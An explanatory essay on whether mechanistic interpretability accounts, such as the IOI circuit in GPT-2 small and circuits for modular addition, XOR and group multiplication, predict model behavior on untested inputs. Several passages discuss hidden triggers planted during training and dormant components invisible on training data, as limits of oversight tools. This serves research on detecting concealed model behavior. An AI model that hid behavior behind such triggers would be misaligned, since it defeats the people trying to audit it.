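# Does understanding a model's mechanism on training inputs predict its behavior off distribution?

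## What is a mechanistic account, and what counts as off distribution?

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes the rules the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules by examining the internal parts of trained networks. A mechanistic account describes how those parts compute the network's output, precisely enough that an experiment could prove the description wrong.

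Researchers build such accounts by studying a network on some set of inputs, usually ones like its training data, but they want the accounts to apply more widely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Tests are finite, and some behavior, such as the response to a hidden trigger that someone planted during training, appears only in situations the testers did not think of. An account that still holds in those situations could predict behavior that nobody had tested. An account that holds only for inputs like those already studied is much less useful for prediction, because researchers could just run the network on those inputs.

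### The running example

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it scores "Mary" higher than "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated IOI sentences by filling in 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

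The model has about 124 million weights, which stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 activations, called the residual stream, which its twelve layers read and add to in turn. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the model's running state for that token.

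Each layer contains twelve attention heads, and these move information from earlier positions to later ones. Write x_i for the state at position i. Leaving aside some rescaling, a head does two things:

- It computes a score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j for position i and each position j up to and including i, then converts the scores into shares A_ij that add up to 1. A head "attends to" position j when that share is large.
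- It adds the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j to the state at position i.

So W_QK controls where the head attends, and W_OV controls what it passes on. Both matrices are weights, while the states x and the shares A are activations. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the state at each position separately. Wang and colleagues mostly did not study these perceptrons.

What they found was a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behavior. It follows a three-step procedure:

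1. Identify the names so far (Mary, John, John). Duplicate Token Heads, acting at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. Remove the name that occurs twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that record from the second "John" and use it to lower the next group's attention to John.
3. Output the name that remains. Name Mover Heads attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to, which by now is mostly "Mary".

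The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the other classes give the model a second way to detect the repetition. Another makes the right answer less likely, possibly as a hedge. The last, the Backup Name Mover Heads, take over most of the copying only when an experimenter disables the regular Name Movers.

### How researchers check an account

The crudest check is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but this gives noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belongs in a given slot and erased the information about which name repeats.

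Ablating everything outside the circuit measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit or account reproduces the full network's behavior on a stated set of inputs. The measure here was the average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. The gap was 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, recovering 87% of the performance. A high figure does not mean that the researchers have found everything. When they disabled all the Name Movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backups. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model diverge, and found some that produced a difference of up to 3.09.

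Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that uses two prompts differing in one respect. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. Any change in the output shows what that activation contributes to the difference between the prompts. Patching from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two results can differ because a component with a backup may be sufficient without being necessary.

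Wang and colleagues used patching to find out what information the heads at the second "John" pass forward. Patching in activations from sentences with different position information shrank the gap between the names at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had an effect of under 8%. The heads therefore pass on mainly the position of the repeated name, with very little information about which name it was.

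Causal abstraction turns this sort of evidence into a formal relation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count a simple algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network if the two match under corresponding interventions. Suppose an algorithm has one intermediate variable, P, the position of the repeated name, which corresponds to the output of the heads just described. In the running example, P is "second" and the algorithm answers "Mary". If P is changed to "first", the value it would have if the sentence began "When John and Mary", the algorithm drops the first name, Mary, and answers "John". If the network also switches to "John" when an experimenter patches in the corresponding activation, the two agree on this pair of sentences. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree, so it allows for partial matches.

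All these measures are averages over some set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that activation patching relies on particular prompt distributions and doesn't show how the model behaves outside them.

### Accounts of activations and accounts of weights

A mechanistic account can include claims about what happened on a dataset and claims about the weights. Wang and colleagues make both kinds about the Name Mover Heads. Across the IOI sentences, these heads gave the right name an average attention share of 0.59, a measure of activations that could differ on another dataset. The researchers also took the model's early state at name tokens, multiplied it by W_OV as though the head attended to that token alone, and read off the highest-scoring output tokens. The name was among the top five over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This result is closer to a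 fact about the weights, because it shows what the head would copy if it attended to a name, whether or not an IOI sentence ever makes it do so. Wang and colleagues ran out of time to do similar checks on the Duplicate Token Heads, so they did not confirm from the matrices that these heads match a token to its earlier copy and pass on its position.

The difference matters for new inputs because a network does not use all its weights on every input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain that weights can be idle because they read from directions in which the current activations have no component, or because they feed a neuron that stays off. A dormant component is a part of the network that is idle on all training inputs but can act on others, so activations recorded on training data cannot show what it does. *Weight Oracles* (2026) similarly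 argues that methods that start from a run on specific inputs cannot reveal hidden behavior unless someone already knows which inputs to try. Bushnaq and colleagues add that many activation-based methods fit simpler functions to the observed activations, which makes it hard to predict how the network will perform on a different distribution. They are arguing for a rival method, which splits the weights into parts, but their point holds independently of that method.

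Writing an account in terms of weights does not make it hold on every input either. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) recovered the known steps of the IOI circuit as pieces of weight matrices. They note that a matrix can be split into pieces in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which pieces the model uses. To determine that, they use activations from a body of text. An account of the weights therefore still needs a scope condition, an explicit statement of the inputs for which it is supposed to hold. For the IOI circuit, one might try "any sentence that introduces two people by name and then repeats exactly one of the names". That condition covers far more sentences than 15 templates do, so it is harder to show that the account holds for all of them.

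### Five kinds of novelty

The training distribution describes which inputs could appear in the training data and how likely each one is. An input is off distribution (or out of distribution) if sampling from the training distribution would never, or almost never, produce it. The term covers at least five situations.

- The input is rare but possible in training, like an IOI sentence about two people with very unusual names. Training may have included a few such cases, too few to shape the output much.
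- The input is longer than anything in training. Solving longer problems than those seen in training is called length generalization. An IOI version might name forty people and repeat all but one.
- The input combines familiar parts in a new way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, took a question about whether an item's price lies between two bounds and replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The arithmetic is unchanged, yet changes of this sort lowered accuracy.
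- The input breaks a correlation between cues. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that triggers the masculine article in Spanish might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and no training example can tell the two apart.
- Someone chose the input on purpose to make the network fail. Such an adversarial input may also be rare, long or oddly combined, but a low average error rate gives little comfort here, because the adversary is looking for the exceptions.

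In every IOI template, the repeated name is also the giver's name, so "drop the name that occurs twice" and "drop the giver" give the same answer on every sentence. This is the kind of correlation Lee and colleagues describe. A passage that mentions Mary a second time before John hands over the drink would distinguish the two rules.

That passage would also be ordinary English, and GPT-2 small learned from a large body of web text. The passage may therefore fall within the model's training distribution, even though it falls outside the set of sentences on which Wang and colleagues built their account. The inputs used to build an account of a language model rarely match the model's training distribution, so a failed prediction may mean only that the researchers studied a narrow range of the inputs the model already handles.

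A model can also fail on familiar kinds of input. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with objects from the original item list. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with the other seven objects. Their scoring was stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, because the model's first word had to be the right name, whereas the 99.3% figure only compares the two names with each other. Even so, swapping one everyday noun for another changed the result almost completely, although no part of the three-step procedure involves the object.

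### Three tasks called prediction

Researchers who report that internal mechanisms predict behavior off distribution may have any of three tasks in mind.

One way to use a mechanistic account is to rank models by how well they should perform off distribution. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted one circuit per object class from each of 48 trained image classifiers, then used the circuits to score each classifier. The score rises when a class's circuit stays similar from one visual style to another, and falls when circuits for different classes resemble each other. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. They assume that similar circuits across styles lead to higher accuracy,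 which they check against data but do not prove. A ranking can help someone choose between two classifiers, but it does not identify the pictures that either one will get wrong.

Another task is to judge, from the activations on a new input, whether the model is using the known mechanism. Huang and colleagues run the model on the new input, take the activation that should hold the mechanism's key variable, and patch it into runs on inputs the model is known to answer correctly. If the patched runs tend to produce the answer the model gave on the new input, the known mechanism probably produced that answer, and the answer is more likely to be right. This method can flag likely errors during deployment, but only after the network has been run on the input.

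The most demanding task is to forecast the output before anyone runs the input. Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to anticipate failures before they show up in behavior, and Sharkey and colleagues call advance prediction harder and more desirable than monitoring. The IOI circuit permits a modest forecast. If a passage repeats both names, a procedure that removes repeated names has nothing left to output, so the model should do worse. Wang and colleagues wrote such passages and found that the model did do worse. The three steps are not enough to predict which name the model would then choose, or how often.

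## Why might a known mechanism cover inputs never tested?

GPT-2 small uses the same weights on a legal contract as on an IOI sentence. This is the main reason to think a mechanistic account could hold beyond the inputs researchers used to find it. The weights determine what the network does with any input, so someone with a correct description of them could work out the output for a new input step by step, as with a program.

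Computer scientists have long used the structure of programs and machines to reason about inputs they haven't tested. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, so it has to get them all right. Testing a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to examine the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. He showed, for example, that if a relation holds before a program's loop starts and each pass preserves it, then it holds after any number of passes, including numbers nobody has tried.

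Dijkstra also told programmers to give their programs a structure that makes such proofs possible. Training does not require a network to have a readable structure, so whether it has one is an empirical question. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave an optimistic answer after studying an image classifier called InceptionV1. They wrote that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". One of their main examples was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. When they set weights by hand according to their understanding of the algorithm, the result closely mimicked the original neurons. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change, and that for small enough circuits such predictions become "questions of mathematical reasoning". They thought that, with enough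 effort, researchers might break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits. They also conceded that they did not know what many of the smaller weights did, and that some rare stimulus other than a curve might make a curve detector fire.

Sharkey and colleagues call accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without understanding a model's internals. In one ambitious use they describe, if researchers could identify every component of a network and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably cannot explain how to make bioweapons, whatever the prompt. Huang and colleagues report a common assumption that a model generalizes if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task.

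### Addition modulo 113

The argument is easiest to follow for a network with few enough possible inputs that researchers can check them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Each input has the form "a b =", where a and b run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

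The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Nanda and colleagues, the finished network works as follows:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, places the number on several circles. For a number a it supplies cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113. The network relies on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding 113 to a number turns its point through k full circles and back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself.
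2. The attention heads and the perceptron layer combine the two numbers by adding their angles. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for w_k b. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(α+β) is cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and sin(α+β) is sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
3. For each possible answer c, with angle γ = w_k c, the output matrices compute cos(α+β−γ), which is cos(α+β) cos γ + sin(α+β) sin γ. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of 113. The matrices add up the results for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

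In the earlier example of 100 + 50, if the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer, c = 37, scores 5, because a+b−c is 113 and every cosine equals 1. For c = 38, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which total about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 away from the right one, reach about 2.6. A single frequency would separate the answers far less clearly. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998.

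The totals depend on a and b only through a+b−c. The gap between 5 and 2.6 is therefore the same for every pair, and checking the 113 possible values of a+b−c is enough to cover all 12,769 inputs. No step depends on whether a pair was in the training set. Each number also comes first in about 34 training pairs and second in about 34 more, so even a pair left out of training combines vectors that training had adjusted.

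Nanda and colleagues checked the account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also examined earlier stages of training, when the network was already perfect on the training pairs but poor on the rest. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, its loss on both sets barely moved, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its performance on the training pairs. This showed that the network was coming to depend on the new method, a change that could be detected on training inputs alone by examining the network's internals, but not its outputs.

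This example is limited in two ways. Nanda and colleagues checked their account on the full table of inputs and already knew that the network did well on the untrained pairs, so they were explaining a success they had seen. The untrained pairs also come from the same table as the training pairs, so although they are new to the network, they are not off distribution in the way that longer problems are, or inputs that break a correlation present in training.

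The network has no behavior to predict outside the table. The formula cos(2πka/113) is defined for a = 500, but the network takes in each number as a separate token with its own vector, and it has no token for 113 or any larger number. It also has no position vector for a third number. An experimenter could invent vectors for 200 and 300 and test whether the network adds them correctly, but the result would depend on the vectors chosen. Networks that add digit by digit can accept longer numbers, so their accuracy on those numbers can be tested.

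### What the argument needs

The argument from shared weights goes through if the following premises hold.

**The account covers all the weights, or at least limits what the rest can do.** In the addition network, the circuit for adding on circles had formed by about pass 9,400, but the network still did badly on untrained pairs. Someone who had correctly described only that circuit would have wrongly predicted success on those pairs. Accuracy on them rose only as training removed the parts that had memorized the training pairs. The assumption that Huang and colleagues report therefore needs a qualification, because a network can contain a correct algorithm and still fail when other parts interfere.

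The account of the finished network also has a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the perceptron layer's output contains the cosines and sines the algorithm requires, but did not explain how the layer computes them. With 12,769 inputs, researchers can fill such a gap by checking every case. The 2024 paper notes that this becomes infeasible for larger input sizes, and that a complete list of cases gives little insight anyway.

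**The new input lies in the domain the account describes.** Every pair in the addition table clearly does, but it can be harder to tell with language. For example, under the scope condition suggested earlier for the IOI circuit, it is unclear whether a sentence that mentions "John Smith" and later "Mr. Smith" counts as repeating a name.

**The approximation errors may stay small on untested inputs.** Suppose the network's score for each answer equals the account's score plus some error. Both are guaranteed to give the same top answer if the gap between the account's top two scores is more than twice the largest error. In the equal-weight example the gap is about 2.4, so errors below 1.2 don't change the top answer.

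Nanda and colleagues found that the five frequencies explain 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the perceptron layer with simple formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. These figures are averages, so the unexplained 5% could be spread evenly over all the pairs or concentrated in a few, and a large enough error on a single pair would change its answer. Researchers can check every pair in a small table, but when there are too many inputs to run, they would need to prove a bound on the error that holds for every input.

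Small doubts about each part of a mechanism also add up. Dijkstra noted that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability about p^N. If researchers were 99% sure of their description of each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and the doubts were independent, they could be only 77% sure that all 26 descriptions were right.

If all the premises hold, the prediction follows without further testing, but the premises are hard to establish for an input that nobody has run.

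### What philosophers say about extrapolating from mechanisms

Philosophers of science have studied the same difficulty in biology and the social sciences, where most generalizations have exceptions. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalization must be invariant to explain something, but need not be a universal law. An invariant generalization describes how a variable Y changes with another variable X, and it continues to hold when someone intervenes on X, which means changing X in a way that can affect Y only through X. For example, barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure affects both. If someone nails the dial at randomly chosen readings, the correlation disappears, so it was not invariant.

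Activation patching is roughly this kind of intervention. A relation that survives patching has passed a test that the barometer's link with storms would fail, which is some reason to expect the relation to hold more widely. Woodward adds that invariance comes in degrees, and that a generalization can hold within one domain but have exceptions outside it. By this standard, the IOI circuit can be a good explanation of the template sentences even if it fails on other text, but its success on the templates does not show which other text it covers.

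Scientists give rats a substance to find out whether it causes cancer in humans. The inference is sound only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both species. But to know that, it seems, scientists would already have to know how the mechanism works in humans, and then they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, which he calls the extrapolator's circle, in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, partly with language models in mind. A version of the problem applies to neural networks. To know that an account of a network's mechanism holds on a new input, researchers must know that no other part of the network interferes there, and the obvious way to find out is to run the input.

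One way around the circle is to assume that a mechanism carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Steel prefers comparative process tracing, in which scientists compare only the stages where the two cases are likely to differ in a way that matters. Sometimes comparing one late stage is enough, because any important earlier difference would show up there. The same idea is central to *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, which holds that a theory of extrapolation has to work with limited information about the target, and even when the model and the target differ in relevant ways.

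Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by molds. They cause cancer in rats, but studies did not find this effect in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species metabolize the poison. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers also found the same type of DNA mutation in living rats and in lab-grown human cells. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without having traced the whole process in a living person.

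A neural network is in some ways an easier case, because a new input runs on the same weights, whereas going from rats to humans means going from one system to another. The closer parallel to that is extrapolating from one network to another, which Trott (2025) studies in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He examined language models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting points. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same time in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network varied more. An account that names particular heads can therefore be true of one network but false of another that differs only in its random starting point. Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system itself, as when a Malaysian irrigation project led landowners to replace field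 workers with machines. A network does not change in this way while it runs, although further training can change it.

Process tracing also suggests what to check on a new input. For the IOI passage that names forty people and repeats all but one, a researcher could run only the earlier layers and see whether the Duplicate Token Heads still attend from each repeated name to its first copy, and whether the S-Inhibition Heads still pick up those positions. If they do, the researcher has some reason to expect the Name Mover Heads to output the remaining name. This takes less computation than a full run, but the researcher has to choose which stages to check, and would leave out a dormant component that had no effect on any of the sentences studied so far.

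## How can an account be exact on training inputs and wrong elsewhere?

A network with two units could compute f(x) = relu(x) + 10·relu(x − 5), where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 is then active when x is above 0, and unit 2 when x is above 5. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 4, unit 1 outputs x and unit 2 outputs 0 on every one of them, so the account "the network outputs x" is exact on those inputs.

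The account also passes the usual checks. Unit 2's activation is zero on every training input, so ablating it to zero or to its average changes nothing, and neither does patching in its activation from another training input. Unit 1 alone recovers 100% of the network's performance on these inputs. But at x = 7, unit 1 outputs 7 and unit 2 adds 10 × 2, so f(7) = 27, while the account predicts 7.

More training on the same inputs would not correct unit 2. The unit is off on those inputs, so small changes to its weights don't affect the output, and fitting the data doesn't adjust them. With an output weight of −10 instead of 10, the network would fit the data equally well, and f(7) would be −13. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and would gradually remove a unit like this one. But weight decay would probably keep a unit that helps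 fit some training inputs the researchers never examined.

Unit 2's weights reveal behavior that can't be seen in its activations on training inputs. It has an input weight of 1, a bias of −5 and an output weight of 10, so it switches on when x exceeds 5, and from there on f(x) = 11x − 50. A reader can therefore predict that f(7) = 27 without running the network. This is easy because x reaches unit 2 directly. In a deep network, a unit's input comes from earlier layers, so researchers also have to know which activations those layers can produce.

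### Two inputs that are always equal

An account can also be wrong about parts that are active throughout training. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. A middle variable, X3, copies X1, and the output, X5, copies X3. X1 therefore causes the output, while X2 and the remaining variable, X4, have no effect on it. But suppose we consider only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1).

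The proposed account is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. In the post, Y1 stands for X2, Y2 for X3 and Y3 for X5, so the account has the wrong input as the cause. It would be correct if Y1 stood for X1.

In the post's version of the causal abstraction test, an experimenter can intervene on the middle variable by setting X3 in the system and Y2 in the account to the same value. The account passes if its three variables always match the system variables they stand for, with or without this intervention.

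| Input (X1, X2) | Middle variable | System (X2, X3, X5) | Account (Y1, Y2, Y3) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | left alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1,1) | left alone | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| (0,0) | set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
| (1,1) | set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| (0,1) | left alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| (1,0) | left alone | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |

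The only other interventions set the middle variable to the value it already has, which changes nothing. The account therefore passes the whole test on (0,0) and (1,1). On (0,1) it predicts an output of 1, but the system outputs 0. An experimenter could discover the mistake only by changing one input without the other, which produces an input outside the set under study. The IOI templates have the same weakness, because the repeated name is always the giver's name.

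In the comments on the puzzle, a reader generalized the example to any system, any account that fits it, and any finite set of n inputs. The reader labels the inputs from 1 to n and builds a new system that matches the original when the label is n or less, but adds 1 to every output value when the label is higher. The account fits the new system on all the original inputs and fails on an input labeled n + 1.

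The post's author gave a simpler version, in which the new system copies the old one on inputs 1 to n, but on input n + 1 returns a value that the account rules out. The two-unit network is an example, since it equals relu(x) up to x = 5 and differs from it above that.

The construction proves that a perfect fit on one set of inputs never guarantees a fit on a larger set, but it doesn't show how often training produces systems like this. The author found "nothing surprising" in the result and concluded that researchers need assumptions to rule such systems out, and should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

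Another reader proposed adding the explicit condition "x_1=x_2" to the account in the puzzle. The reader argued that networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all their usual inputs and fail on a few special ones, and that an account of the usual case is still worth having. The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but objected that the account would still be a bad explanation of (0,0) and (1,1), because X2 does not cause the output there either.

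The scope condition prevents a false prediction about (0,1) but does not supply a true one. It also depends on someone noticing that the two inputs are always equal. The equality is obvious with two binary inputs, but a large body of text contains many correlations that nobody has listed.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find scope conditions by experiment. They divide the inputs into a region where the account works well and one where it does not, using interchange intervention results for individual pairs of inputs rather than the average accuracy over all pairs. They then look for what distinguishes the two regions. This can reveal limits that an average would hide, but only if the inputs include some on which the account fails. Given only (0,0) and (1,1), the method would put both in the good region.

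### Many accounts can fit equally well

A trained network can have many candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them for a network that computes XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

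They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for every way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps under interventions. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", then accepts either. The same network matched both algorithms with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' steps to neurons.

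The median number of readings grew from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

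XOR has only four basic inputs, so the data can rule out few candidate circuits. Language models have vastly more possible inputs, but also vastly more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

They also consider the reply that having several explanations is harmless if each one predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. This is right on the four basic inputs, because every valid explanation gives the same outputs there. For a new input, the choice of explanation matters if the explanations predict different outputs.

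In 2026, experimenters tested whether rival subcircuits of other small XOR networks do disagree. They trained one network on noisy versions of 0 and 1. Its two best subcircuits behaved so similarly under added noise and on stretched inputs such as (0,10) that comparing outputs could not show which explained the network better. When the experimenters changed neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network, keeping them within their usual range, one subcircuit tracked the full network slightly better than the other. But when they pushed neurons outside the subcircuits to unusual values, the full network's output changed in ways that neither subcircuit predicted.

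In another network, trained with almost no noise, the leading subcircuits agreed on the four basic inputs and diverged widely elsewhere. One did better under noise and another did better on stretched inputs, so their ranking depended on the test. The subcircuits likely diverged because clean training data, unlike noisy data, don't cover the area around the four points and so don't constrain the network there. If that carries over to larger networks, rival accounts of a network will tend to agree where training has constrained it and conflict where it has not, which is where predictions would be most useful. The evidence so far comes from a handful of tiny networks.

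Researchers also have freedom in how they translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the translation may be any reversible function, however complicated. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task with a flexible enough translation, even though the models could not do the task.

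Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem, but the account then depends on the network storing information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, so a perfect score with a simple translation may still be informative. With an unrestricted translation, a perfect score is no reason to trust the account on new inputs, since even a random network can get one.

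### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have also reached different accounts of a network when they could inspect every weight and run every possible input. The network's task extends the modular addition described earlier. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and together they form the group S5. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network has to output their product, ab, the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

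Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace, or diagonal sum, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

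For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), twice the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found. In the main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, which records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd. In their account, neurons track where particular objects end up. One neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the sum is zero if and only if the product sends object 1 to position 5. Otherwise, either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed fires, which rules out that placement.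 Together, the 25 pairings of an object with a position identify the product. The rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5 form a coset.

Their evidence looked strong. Across 228 networks trained on S5 or its six-object counterpart, over 99% of neurons showed the coset pattern to some degree. They also tested the account with interventions on 128 S5 networks. If only cancellation matters, reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions should leave accuracy unchanged, while reversing just one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with one reversed. Replacing relu with the absolute value, which keeps the negative sums that relu discards, cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

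Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the ReLU step. The coset account left many of the weights undetermined, and some choices of those weights would make the network perform badly. Wu and colleagues propose that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that a representation's matrices permute. This implies both the representations and the coset pattern.

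The new account also explains the earlier observation that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs at least 5 vectors and 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors, while the rarer one needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs of a minimum accuracy. They built an idealized network that follows an account exactly, calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones, and counted the inputs on which the right answer's lead was too large for that error to overturn. They applied this method to 100 networks that were trained on S5 and had an average accuracy of 100%. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45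 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. They guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and the researchers found that many of these did not follow the account.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an account, because the error estimates may be too pessimistic. The interventions by Stander and colleagues are also weak evidence that a network uses the coset method, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been using it and got results in the same direction.

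Later theory partly explains why representations keep appearing. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how training makes representations compete within a network. Its fullest description covers groups in which the order of combination makes no difference, such as addition modulo 113, so it does not cover S5, where order matters.

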